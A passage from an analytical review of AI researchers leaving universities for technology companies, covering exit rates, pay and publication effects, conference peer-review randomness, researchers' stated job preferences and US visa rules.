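| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% | 49% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 10% |
| All | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 29% |

With an exit rate r, the share of a group still in academia after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. At the 2021 rate of 3.4%, the share remaining after ten years would be 0.966¹⁰, or 0.71, so 29% would have left. At the 2010 rate of 2.2%, 20% would have left. But only about 70% of leavers were still in industry five years later, so the net loss at the 2021 rate is closer to 20% than 29%. The figure for the under-40s is even more hypothetical, because anyone over 30 at the start would move into the older group within the ten years.

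Many of these exits are probably PhD students with a published paper who graduate and join a company. Suppose 100 people are on a university payroll, 15 of them are PhD students with a paper, and each stays for three years after publishing it. Five graduate every year. If three of those five go to companies, which is about the usual proportion in computing, the exit rate is 3% even if no professors or postdocs leave.

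Exit rates by age fit this explanation. About 11% of academic AI researchers under 30 left each year, compared with 2.5% of those between 30 and 45 and 0.6% of those over 45. These figures add up all the destinations that Akcigit and colleagues list. A rising exit rate could therefore mean that universities were training more PhD students, rather than that researchers had become more eager to leave.

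The rate for people aged 40 and over is better evidence of a change among established academics, because few people that age are students. It rose from 0.6% to 1.1%, which agrees with the increase that Gofman and Jin found among professors. Even at 1.1% a year, about nine in ten would still be in academia a decade later. Not all of those who left went to technology companies, since researchers over 45 tended to move into health care.

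### The move to large firms after 2017

Akcigit and colleagues define an incumbent as a firm more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. By 2017, about 2.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 were leaving for incumbents each year. This later rose to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Older researchers also moved to incumbents slightly more often. The increase coincided with *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers keep improving when trained on more data with more compute, and Akcigit and colleagues argue that this favoured large companies that already had both.

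The age limit may have produced some of the increase. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018. If Akcigit and colleagues measured a firm's age in the year of the move, a researcher who joined Google in 2015 counted as going to a young firm, and one who joined in 2020 as going to an incumbent. Facebook, founded in 2004, was too young to count as an incumbent at any point in the period. Reclassifying Google would have lowered the rate for young firms, so it can't explain the whole increase unless other young firms hired enough extra people to keep that rate from falling.

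The timing also doesn't show that transformers caused the change. Top salaries had been climbing since the early 2010s, and the companies that paid most were often the ones with the most computers. Payroll records cover salaries but not computers, so they can't show which of these attracted people. They do make it less likely that young researchers mainly wanted to commercialise their own ideas, because more of them would then probably have joined small firms.

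### Side jobs

Among AI researchers whose main job was in academia, an average of 9.9% had a second job outside it from 2001 to 2016, and 11.5% did from 2017 to 2021. The share of their earnings from such jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both measures barely changed among scientists in all fields.

Among all people whose main job was in academia, 12.8% also had an employer outside it in the later period, a higher share than among AI researchers. AI researchers stand out for how much they earn from second jobs. For academic workers in general, these jobs brought in only 3.7% of earnings. The true figure for AI researchers is probably higher, because professors usually consult as independent contractors, whose fees do not appear in unemployment insurance records. Professors whose company job pays more than the university one are also missing, since they count as having left.

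### Women and foreign-born researchers

Women's share of academic AI researchers rose from 16% in the early 2000s to 29% around 2020, while their share in industry rose only from 19% to 23%. Over the same period, women's share of the top 10% of earners rose from 8% to 18% in academia but only from 11% to 12% in industry.

Women in industry earned on average 73% of what men earned in 2001–2010 and 72% in 2011–2021, while in academia the figure rose from 79% to 83%. Among the top tenth of earners in industry, the pay gap between men and women widened from 20% to 28%. Women therefore gained less than men from the rise in company pay, which might make leaving universities less attractive to them. But women's share of academic researchers would also have risen if universities had admitted more female PhD students, and the published figures do not separate students from staff.

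The share of AI researchers in industry who were born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021. Increases in the shares born in China (3.8 percentage points) and India (2.0) account for nearly all of the fall. All three groups still grew in number, with industry gaining about 4,300 US-born researchers, 2,300 born in China and 1,200 born in India. The growth in companies' AI research did not displace Americans, but it depended heavily on people from abroad. Several foreign-born groups earned more on average than the US-born.

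### What changed after researchers moved

To find out what a move to industry does to somebody's work, Akcigit and colleagues used an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the effect separately for each year before and after the move. They compared academics who joined industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who changed universities. In simplified form, they estimated

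outcome = person's usual level + (field × age × year) + β for each year since the move

The first term removes fixed differences between people. The second removes whatever was happening to everyone of the same age in the same field that year. What remains, β, is how far those who joined industry had drifted from those who changed universities. For papers, patents and earnings β is on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage change is e^β − 1. Three years after the move β for the number of papers was −1.04, and e^−1.04 is 0.35, a fall of about 65%. (Akcigit and colleagues round it to 63%, 64% and 65% in different places.)

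They left out the calendar year before each move. People often slow down while they look for a job, so including that year would make the baseline unreliable. They also kept only people who had spent four years on university payrolls and then four years outside academia, so the results do not apply to the sizeable minority who came back sooner.

| Years after the move | Chance of publishing in a year | Number of papers | Earnings |
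|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 points | −25% | +34% |
| 1 | −29 points | −49% | +45% |
| 2 | −29 points | −59% | +57% |
| 3 | −30 points | −65% | +63% |

About 65% of the leavers had published in the baseline year, so a drop of 30 percentage points means nearly half of those who would have published did not. The chance of publishing fell for a year and then levelled off, but the number of papers kept falling, which suggests that those who still published were publishing less. Miserocchi and colleagues also found that people who joined the largest technology firms published less afterwards.

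Leavers' patents rose by 530%, but the base was very small. The average went from 0.06 patents a year to about 0.38. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a little over double the old rate to about eighteen times it. The chance of getting any patent in a given year rose from 4% to 10%, so in any given year most leavers still got none.

The earnings result fits the older research on pay and academic freedom. Among scientists in all fields, moving to industry raised pay by 23% relative to changing universities, so staying in academia cost about 19% of the industry salary. That is not far from the quarter of their pay that Stern's biologists gave up to publish. In AI the premium was 63%, so staying cost about 39%.

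The groups were not closely matched before the move. Leavers wrote 2.1 papers a year and earned around $57,000, while people who changed universities wrote 3.4 and earned around $90,000 (salaries are converted from logarithms). The regression compares people of the same age and allows for fixed differences of this kind, but the typical leaver was evidently a student, a postdoc or another junior researcher. A 63% raise on $57,000 gives about $93,000, an ordinary professional salary far below the $1.94 million at the top. This does not include any raise that people who changed universities also received.

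The 65% loss of papers needs the same caution, because the event study combines two causes. Some new PhDs leave research for jobs such as software engineering, where they would publish less at any employer. Others still do research, but their companies prevent or discourage them from publishing. The evidence that trends did not differ before the move is convincing for papers, but the patent estimates for those years were so noisy that only a very large difference would have shown up.

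### Whether the best researchers leave

Payroll records show how many papers a researcher wrote but not how good the papers were. To assess quality, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used publication records in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. These records show a move when the employer listed on a researcher's papers changes from a university to a company. Researchers were more likely to move if they worked on deep learning, were cited often, were early in their careers or were men. Google and Facebook were among the main destinations. After the move, a researcher's citation rank rose at first, then fell the longer they stayed in industry.

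*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, used a different database and reached the same conclusion about who moves. It also found that the movers' later work tended to be less novel and to have less impact. Companies may have steered them towards products, as Aghion and colleagues' model predicts. Or companies may have kept the most original results secret, so that the published papers seemed less original than the research was. The decline may also reflect when people move. Researchers get the most offers after exceptionally successful papers, and their next few papers would probably have been less successful wherever they worked.

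Publication records miss researchers who join a company and never publish again. Highly cited researchers are more likely to keep publishing from a company, which would make the best researchers look more likely to leave, compared with everyone else, than they really are. Payroll data include people whether or not they publish, and there the average leaver had written fewer papers a year than the average academic who changed universities. Most leavers are not stars, although young stars may well leave more often than other people of their age.

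The blind spot also affects the best-known statistic on the subject, that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were "100 times more likely to move to industry the following year" than ten-year veterans with average citations. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, cites the 2025 study for this figure, but the study's abstract doesn't include it. The essay, which urges universities not to copy companies' hiring methods, also appeared in *Nature* as *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*.

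As the essay makes clear, the 100 comes from a statistical model. It compares the predicted chances of leaving for young stars and for veterans, who differ in both career stage and citations, so it doesn't measure the effect of either alone. Since nobody can have more than a 100% chance of leaving, the veterans' chance must be at most 1% a year. If it were 0.1%, the stars' chance would be 10%, which is high but close to the 11% a year at which all AI researchers under 30 were leaving university payrolls. Repeating the claim as "young stars are 100 times likelier to leave than other academics" is a mistake, because the comparison is only with a group that hardly ever leaves.

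Even if the ratio is right, stars are a small share of the people who leave. Suppose 10,000 academics include 100 early-career stars who leave at 10% a year, and the overall exit rate is 3.4%. Then 340 people leave each year, and ten of them are stars.

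## 2017 to 2020: conference papers become a route into large companies

Companies can identify outstanding young researchers in computer science by reading conference papers, which are public, name their authors, and have been reviewed by experts. Universities also use these papers to decide whom to hire and promote. By the late 2010s, a paper at an AI conference did more for a researcher's chances at a large technology company than at a university.

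### How papers tell rival employers whom to hire

A company's rivals see only the public part of its researchers' work. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023) tested whether rivals act on what they see. It matched the LinkedIn profiles of more than 40,000 people with PhDs from 60 leading US computer science departments to their conference papers and patent applications. Among those working for companies other than Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple, researchers with a new paper but no matching patent application were 27% more likely than similar coworkers without a paper to change employers in the next year. They were also 51% more likely to move to one of those six large companies.

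Ambitious researchers may write papers because they already plan to leave, so Wu also used a delay in patent law. About a quarter of company papers describe work that the company tried to patent at around the same time, and other researchers tend to cite these papers more. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so during that time the employer knows the work was worth protecting, while rivals have only the paper. At first, researchers whose papers had matching patent applications were less likely to leave than those whose papers had none. Once the applications became public, they became more likely to leave. Over three years, they were 13% more likely to change employers and 35% more likely to join one of the six. Their talent and ambition had presumably not changed, so rivals had probably learned how valuable the work was. Wu later reported in a summary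 of the study that computer scientists who published at conferences were twice as likely as similar coworkers to join a top technology firm the next year.

Publishing therefore has a drawback for companies, because it shows rivals whom to poach. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed explains that companies allow it anyway because scientists prefer to publish and can insist on it when they are scarce. Using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications, Ahmed found that recruiting led companies to publish more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were trying to hire. Unlike Stern's biologists, who had given up part of their salary for the right to publish, AI researchers in a tight market could publish and still get the higher salary.

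### Where 150,000 computer scientists went

Wu later joined Miserocchi and another economist to compare universities and companies directly. They collected papers from 89 computer science conferences and matched the authors to their online career profiles. This gave them about 150,000 people who had published at least one paper between 2000 and 2023, of whom a little over half had PhDs. They recorded where the PhDs were working three years after graduating.

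| PhD graduates working in | Class of 2005 | Class of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 61% | 47% |
| – on the tenure track | 26% | 15% |
| Industry | 39% | 53% |
| – at one of the six large firms | 5% | 11% |

The share of graduates at the six firms doubled, but other companies accounted for more of the move to industry. Their share rose from 34% to 42%, eight of the 14 points industry gained. Academia lost 14 points, 11 of them on the tenure track. The change was slightly sharper among graduates of the 50 leading departments, so it was not only weaker graduates who went to the large firms.

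Among people with PhDs, the average chance of a first job at one of the six firms was 7.6%, and it was 0.7 percentage points higher for each AI paper they had published before graduating. AI papers made no clear difference to the chance of a postdoc, and people with more of them were slightly less likely to get a tenure-track job. People with more papers at other computer science conferences were slightly more likely to get a tenure-track job and slightly less likely to join one of the large firms.

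The same was true later in people's careers. Researchers at smaller companies who published an AI paper were about twice as likely as usual to move to one of the six firms the next year, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Their chance of moving to academia was only half a point higher. Academics with an AI paper were also about twice as likely as usual to move to one of the six, but their usual rate was only 0.6% a year.

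None of this shows that the papers caused the moves. Students who already want to work at Google may choose AI topics and submit to AI conferences for that reason. Separating the two explanations would require accepting and rejecting papers at random, then comparing where the accepted and rejected authors went.

### How much chance there is in acceptance

Conferences already do something a little like that unintentionally. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS repeated the 2014 experiment on a larger scale, again sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, reported it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2021).

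| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| **Disagreement** | **25.9%** | **23.0%** |
| Disagreement if committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| **Accepted papers that the other committee rejected** | **about 50%** | **50.6%** |

The disagreement rate looks low because most submissions are fairly easy to reject. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. (Miserocchi and colleagues cite the 2014 experiment for a figure of 60%, but the organisers' own counts give 50%.) Random selection would have been worse, with the second committee rejecting more than three-quarters of the first committee's choices. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on only about 40 acceptances per committee.

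Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the referees. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that referees agree on + this referee's general leniency + this referee's own opinion of the paper

After they removed the leniency, the other two parts varied by almost the same amount (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other referees did not share. They also counted citations seven years later. Accepted papers with higher scores did not have more citations. Among rejected papers, scores and citations were weakly linked, which suggests that referees recognise weak papers better than they rank good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

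In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the editors responsible for the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of the replies the editor thought the paper was borderline, in 45% the editor stood by the original decision, and in 7% the editor sided with the other committee. Being more selective would not make the decisions more consistent. If the conference had taken only the papers that the committees chose for talks and short highlights, one committee would have picked 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), the longer paper on the experiment, reaches the same conclusion about selectivity.

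The experiment had a flaw, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. This would have exaggerated how much the two committees disagreed.

For a student, luck of this kind can now affect a company career as well as an academic one. Cortes, who worked at Google, and Lawrence noted that companies had begun to count papers at top conferences in their performance reviews. They advised against it because good and bad luck have little time to even out in the year or two that a review covers.

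### The ICLR comparison

ICLR publishes both rejected and accepted papers, so Miserocchi and colleagues could follow the careers of both groups of authors. They used each author's first submission and excluded anyone who had worked at one of the six firms the year before. This left 5,826 authors with accepted papers and 11,963 with rejected ones.

ICLR's editors use their own judgement rather than a fixed cut-off score, so acceptance does not jump at any one score, and researchers cannot compare authors just above and just below a cut-off.

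Comparing everyone would not be fair either. The typical score was 6.3 for accepted authors' papers and 4.0 for rejected ones, and the accepted authors were more likely to have worked at a large firm in the past. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones. They estimated each person's chance of acceptance, p, from the referees' scores, the number of co-authors, age, gender, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs. Each accepted author counted once, and each rejected author counted

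weight = p / (1 − p)

Suppose 100 authors each had an 80% chance of getting in. About 80 got in and 20 didn't, so each of the 20 counts four times to stand in for the 80. Among 100 authors with a 10% chance, ten got in and 90 didn't, so each of the 90 counts as one ninth. Miserocchi and colleagues chose these probabilities so that, after reweighting, the two groups had the same average on all these characteristics.

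The last step was a difference-in-differences comparison of the share of authors working at the six firms, with the reweighted rejected authors as the control group. Acceptance raised the share by 2.9 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years.

| Where the author was before submitting | Average effect over three years, before reweighting | After reweighting |
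|---|---|---|
| Anywhere outside the six firms | 2.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Student or postdoc | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Other university post | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Smaller company | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The estimate for smaller companies is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The effect is clearest for students and postdocs, for whom it reached 9.4 points by the third year. Companies seem to use papers mostly to find people early in their careers, which fits the high exit rates of young researchers in the payroll records.

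Among all authors, the share working at the six firms rose by about 8 percentage points after an acceptance and 3.5 points after a rejection. One accepted paper therefore more than doubled the increase, but roughly nine in ten authors with an accepted paper still worked or studied elsewhere.

The evidence is good but thinner than the figure of 18,000 suggests. The main estimates use 50,994 yearly records, nine per person, so they cover only about 5,700 people. The average effect is 4.4 points, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 7.2. After reweighting, the two groups had identical employment at large firms in the three years before the conference, but the weights force this match, so it is not independent evidence of parallel trends.

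The weights also can't account for everything an editor sees. Even after reweighting, accepted papers scored 0.4 points higher on average. If they were better in ways that companies would have noticed anyway, the estimate overstates the effect of acceptance. The estimate could also be too low, because rejected authors usually try again elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later came out in other venues. If ICLR's rejected authors did the same, many of them soon had a publication too, and the comparison understates the value of a publication.

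Acceptance may also work partly by making authors more confident. A student whose first paper gets in may apply for jobs that they would otherwise have thought out of reach. Miserocchi and colleagues observed the jobs people took, but not their applications or offers, so they can't fully separate this effect from companies' interest.

### Recruiters at the conference

Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to hold recruiting events. Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025, and Microsoft, Apple and IBM did so at least five times each. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted were about 10 percentage points more likely to be working for a sponsor within three years.

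This may not mean that the booths matter much, since the six firms sponsor almost every year and would attract these people anyway. Smaller companies provide better evidence because they sponsor only in some years. Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance raised students' and postdocs' chances of joining one of that year's smaller sponsors within a year by about a percentage point. They found no increase for companies that had sponsored the previous conference or would sponsor the next one. Meeting recruiters in person therefore seems to help, but far less than acceptance does overall.

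### Men and women

Among the students and postdocs, an accepted paper led men and women to different employers. Acceptance made men 1.8 percentage points more likely to work at one of the six firms in the year of the conference and 9.4 points more likely three years later, but it did not improve their chances of a tenure-track job. Women were 2.8 points more likely to work at one of the six at first, but the effect then ranged from −3 to 2 points. Their chance of a tenure-track job rose by 4 points in the year of the conference and by about 7 points in the next two years.

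Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities were trying to hire more women, as they were in economics. That would explain the women's academic jobs, but not why an accepted paper helped them so little in getting jobs at the large firms. Those firms may have made women fewer offers, or women may have turned down more of them. Women were paid less in industry, which gives some reason why they might have turned offers down.

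The study included 728 women and 2,354 men. In the comparison without reweighting, only 218 women had an accepted paper, so an effect of 7 percentage points amounts to about 15 women. A few departments' hiring decisions could change the split between women and men.

### What the movers published afterwards

Miserocchi and colleagues compared the publications of researchers whose first recorded career move was to one of the six large firms with those of researchers whose first move was onto the tenure track, over the five years before and after the move. Before moving, the firms' recruits published more, especially in AI. Afterwards their output fell and stayed low, while the new professors' output dipped slightly and then started growing again.

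| Years after the move | All papers | AI papers | Other computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −34% | −30% | −36% |
| 3 | −52% | −40% | −62% |
| 5 | −57% | −46% | −65% |

These percentages are the gap between the two groups as a share of what the firms' recruits had published before moving, so they include the new professors' growth as well as the recruits' decline.

The recruits also became about 11 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year that was cited within three years, from a base of 26%. But their chance of publishing a highly cited AI paper rose from 0.8% a year to about 1.2%. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* had found that movers' work became less influential on average. Both findings can be true if companies keep most results private and publish a few important ones. Some of the extra citations may also come from coworkers, a possibility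 Miserocchi and colleagues have yet to check.

Among AI subjects, publishing fell least in language processing, where large firms had the biggest advantage in data and compute. Outside AI, it fell sharply in security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry about these fields in particular, because the decline leaves fewer outside researchers to check whether companies' systems are safe.

### Why the payroll study gives a different figure

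Akcigit and colleagues found that people who had left academia published 65% fewer papers after three years. The figure here is 52%, but the two studies compared different groups of people.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People who moved | Academics who joined any employer other than a university | Researchers who joined one of six large firms |
| Control group | Academics who changed universities | Researchers who started on the tenure track |
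| Papers counted | All those in a general database | Those at 89 computer science conferences |

The payroll study compares academics who leave for industry with academics who move to another university. The second group includes established professors, who can carry on with their research after the move. The comparison with new professors estimates how much more someone would have published in the academic job that competes most directly with Google. New professors need papers to get tenure, so this comparison sets a high standard.

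A larger fall in the payroll study is still not surprising, because that study includes people who went to hospitals, banks and small companies, where many may have stopped doing research. The six large firms employ many engineers who don't publish, but during this period they also ran some of the most productive research laboratories in the field.

### The missing papers

From their results, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 papers in other areas of computer science each year because researchers choose the six firms over academic posts. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that it could be too high or too low, because the recruits' output was already rising faster than the new professors' before the move.

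Dividing each total by the fifth-year loss per person (0.099 AI papers and 0.183 others) gives between 10,600 and 10,800 researchers. The calculation seems to assume that more than 10,000 people at the six firms would otherwise have published like tenure-track professors. Universities did not have that many posts to offer, and many of these people would probably have joined another company. The calculation also counts a paper three times when three of its authors moved, unless it allows for co-authors.

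Universities also replace many of the people they lose. If a candidate chooses Google and the department hires its second choice, the public loses only the difference between what the two would have published. The number of missing papers is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the loss from hiring by these six firms. It leaves out smaller companies, which hired more of the new PhDs than the six did.

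## 2019 to 2021: what AI researchers said they wanted from a job

Between November 2019 and January 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed recent graduates about what they wanted from a job. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reported the answers of 254 people with AI-related PhDs from 20 leading American universities. They cared most about growth opportunities, colleagues, freedom to pursue their research interests and interesting technical problems. Salary ranked lower, and access to compute and data ranked near the bottom. They rated universities slightly above large companies, although most graduates of the same programmes were working for companies.

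### What came first and what came last

Aiken and colleagues searched dissertations for 100 keywords likely to appear in AI research. They identified nearly 3,500 people who had graduated between 2014 and 2018, found email addresses for 2,325 of them, and got complete answers from 11%.

The survey used much the same list of factors in three questions. Respondents first picked up to five factors that had mattered most when they chose a job after the PhD. They then rated how important each factor was in making a job attractive (extremely, somewhat or not at all). In the third question, they scored a typical job in each of two randomly chosen sectors on the factors, using a five-point scale, so about 100 people rated each sector.

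Between 64% and 70% of the 254 respondents called each of the top four factors extremely important. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the order within the top four means little. "Growth opportunities" can cover promotions and raises as well as learning, so some respondents who rated it highly may have had money in mind.

About half of respondents rated location and salary extremely important. Social impact, family and access to compute and data had the lowest average scores, though a majority called every factor at least somewhat important.

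Respondents gave slightly different answers about past decisions. Location mattered more, with 63% naming it as one of the main reasons they chose their first job. Social impact mattered less, which suggests that people think about it more when imagining an ideal job than when choosing a real one.

Many of the respondents probably needed little compute, so its low ranking doesn't show that AI researchers were indifferent to it. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) covers 1,757 graduates from the same CSET records. Only 406 came from computer science departments, while 782 were engineers and 85 had trained in medicine. The search phrases included "random forest", a statistical method that often runs well on a laptop. The survey also closed a few months before OpenAI published the large language model GPT-3, after which complaints about university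 computers became much louder.

### How they rated employers

| Sector | Would consider a job there | Strongest points of a typical job |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 75% | Colleagues and culture, technical challenges, research interests |
| Large company | 68% | Pay, compute and data |
| Small company | 44% | Growth opportunities |
| Non-profit | 34% | Social impact |
| Government | 31% | Social impact |

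Averaged over all the factors, academia scored highest, with large companies close behind. Respondents found academic jobs unattractive only on pay, and even there universities scored above government and non-profits. Large companies also scored well on technical challenges and growth, so few respondents can have thought that taking a company job meant giving up interesting work. Government scored lowest on growth, colleagues and research interests, three of the four factors that respondents valued most.

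In the survey, colleagues and culture were among academia's best features. This is only weak evidence that university culture doesn't drive people out, because those who disliked it enough to leave were less likely to be among the respondents. The list also had no entry for pressure to publish, grant applications or teaching, so anyone who left because of these could only have said so indirectly.

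### Who answered

Among the respondents, 54% worked in academia and 38% in the private sector. CSET had earlier collected the CVs of graduates from the same programmes and found 34% in academia and 60% in the private sector. If those proportions hold for the 2,325 people who received the survey, about 17% of the academics replied, compared with 7% of the company staff. Aiken and colleagues suggest that academics may be more willing to answer surveys and that their addresses are easier to find. The respondents were similar to the wider group in gender, nationality and country of employment.

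Too many academics would not matter if everyone had the same tastes, but respondents were most likely to consider a job in the sector where they already worked. Aiken and colleagues did not publish the size of this preference, but it is possible to work out how large it would have to be to change the result. Let g be the gap, in percentage points, between people already in a sector and everyone else in their willingness to consider a job there. Replacing the survey's mix of employers with the mix in the CVs gives

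academia: 75 − (0.54 − 0.34)g = 75 − 0.20g

large companies: 68 + (0.60 − 0.38)g = 68 + 0.22g

| Gap between insiders and others | Would consider academia | Would consider a large company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 68% |
| 17 points | 72% | 72% |
| 40 points | 67% | 77% |

If company researchers were 17 points more willing than professors to consider a company job, academia's lead would disappear. The gap may well be that large, so the survey can't establish that AI PhDs as a whole preferred universities. It does show that both sectors appealed to most of them, because both figures stay near or above two-thirds in all three cases.

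Other surveys of AI researchers also tend to underrepresent the people companies want most. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and compared those who replied with a sample of those who didn't. The respondents were more likely to work in academia and had weaker citation records.

### Stated and revealed preferences

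In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), their second report on the survey, Aiken and colleagues broke down the careers that respondents remembered wanting when they began the PhD. Among careers in the United States, 32% had been interested only in academia, 12% only in the private sector, and 48% in both. In the CV data, however, people working for companies outnumbered academics by nearly two to one.

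Some of this gap comes from who replied, and some from reading too much into the word "consider". Because 75% and 68% add up to 143%, at least 43% of respondents were open to both kinds of job, and anyone in that group who joins Google has not acted against a stated preference.

Academic jobs are also harder to get, and only a small minority of computer science PhDs reach the tenure track. Respondents scoring a "typical" academic job may have pictured a professorship when the job on offer was a postdoc. The survey doesn't distinguish people who turned down a university job from people who were never offered one.

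Rating scales are particularly poor at measuring pay. Academia had the higher average score and was strong on factors that respondents said mattered most, so their combined answers would predict that most of them would choose it. But a researcher who rates a doubled salary as extremely attractive cannot give a higher rating to one ten times as large. Stern's comparison of job offers avoided this problem because each offer included a dollar figure. The CSET answers rank the factors but don't show how much pay respondents would give up for better colleagues or more freedom.

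People may also adjust their opinions to fit the job they took. The survey assigned sectors at random to limit this, but the ratings still slightly favoured respondents' own employers. A later CSET note on the same survey shows a similar leaning in a question that wasn't about respondents' own jobs. Half of them ranked what a country needs to build up its AI talent. More than 75% of academics put government research funding in the top three, compared with 50% of those in the private sector. A strong private sector made the top three for 46% of academics and 71% of those in the private sector. Either each group had learned what its own sector needed, or people who already thought this way had sorted themselves into the two sectors.

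For moves abroad, researchers' intentions can be roughly compared with their behaviour. Respondents working in the United States put their chance of moving abroad at some point in their careers at 40% on average. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced scientists through the addresses on their papers and found that 20% to 30% of those with AI-related PhDs had left the country within 15 years. The figures cover different people and lengths of time, but they suggest that stated plans give a fair idea of how common leaving is, but not of the exact share.

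### Citizens and international graduates

Respondents' reasons for choosing a first job differed more clearly by immigration status than by most other characteristics. The table shows the share who put each reason among their top five.

| | US citizens (146 people) | International PhDs working in the US (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | 41% | 61% |
| Immigration concerns | 0% | 44% |
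| Being near family and friends | 43% | 12% |

When Aiken and colleagues asked what makes a job attractive in general, international graduates gave salary about the same importance as other graduates did. The two groups also agreed on research interests, growth and technical challenges. International graduates cited salary more often only when explaining decisions they had actually made. Respondents could name no more than five reasons, and international graduates rarely named family, which left more room for salary. Their circumstances may therefore explain the difference as well as their tastes do.

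Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, compared with 12% of the non-citizens working in other countries, a group of only 24 people. Most of those who had difficulties in the United States said this made them more likely to leave the country.

Zwetsloot and colleagues found similar concerns in a wider group. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 524 in 27 countries completed the survey. Asked what they would weigh in moving to another country, 91% chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, 60% personal relations and 47% ease of immigration. Among those living in the United States, 69% called visa problems a serious obstacle to good AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada.

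These authors fit the term "AI researchers" better than people whose dissertations contain a keyword. But the question was about countries, and "professional opportunities" covers both a professorship at Stanford and a job at Google, so the 91% doesn't show which of the two a researcher would choose.

### How visa rules affect the choice of employer

A foreign student who finishes a science or engineering PhD in the United States can usually work there for up to three years under a scheme called Optional Practical Training (OPT). Many then need an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that the employer must apply for. In the years these studies cover, the government issued companies at most 85,000 new H-1Bs a year and held a lottery when more people applied. In the 2022 fiscal year, about 42% of applicants succeeded. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the limit.

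The exemption should push foreign graduates towards universities, which can sponsor a visa without a lottery. The time limit on OPT pushes the other way. If the chance of success in each lottery is 42%, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.42)ⁿ

A graduate who joins a company immediately has time to enter the visa lottery about three times, which gives an 80% chance of winning. A graduate who first spends two of the three OPT years as a postdoc has time to enter only once, with a 42% chance. One student told Fry and Glennon that the postdoc route was "much riskier" for this reason. A university can sponsor another visa so that the postdoc doesn't use up the OPT period, but a researcher who later moves to a company will generally have to enter the lottery then.

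The rules also favour large companies over small ones. Sponsorship costs money and may fail, and a start-up is less likely than Google to have lawyers who handle it routinely.

In *Immigrant scientist career choices and the shape of science*, an earlier presentation of their project, Fry and Glennon said that visa rules alone should lead more immigrants into academia. They noted that Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado had found that tighter visa limits raised the share of foreign-born graduates in academia, while Kahn and MacGarvie had found no strong effect among science PhDs who stayed in the country.

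AI graduates did the opposite of what the exemption predicts. Fry and Glennon counted as immigrants those who had taken their first degree abroad.

| | First degree in the US | First degree in China, India or another lower-income Asian country | First degree elsewhere abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in industry | 51% | 70% | 58% |
| First job at a leading AI employer | 26% | 51% | 38% |
| Company internship during the PhD | 27% | 55% | 43% |

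Some of these differences come from the universities and departments that people attended, their publications and their advisers' links with companies. After allowing for these, the Asian group, nearly all from China and India, was still 16 percentage points more likely than US-educated graduates to start in industry and 18 points more likely to start at a leading AI employer. The other immigrants were 4 points more likely to start in industry, a gap that could be due to chance, and 9 points more likely to start at a leading AI employer.

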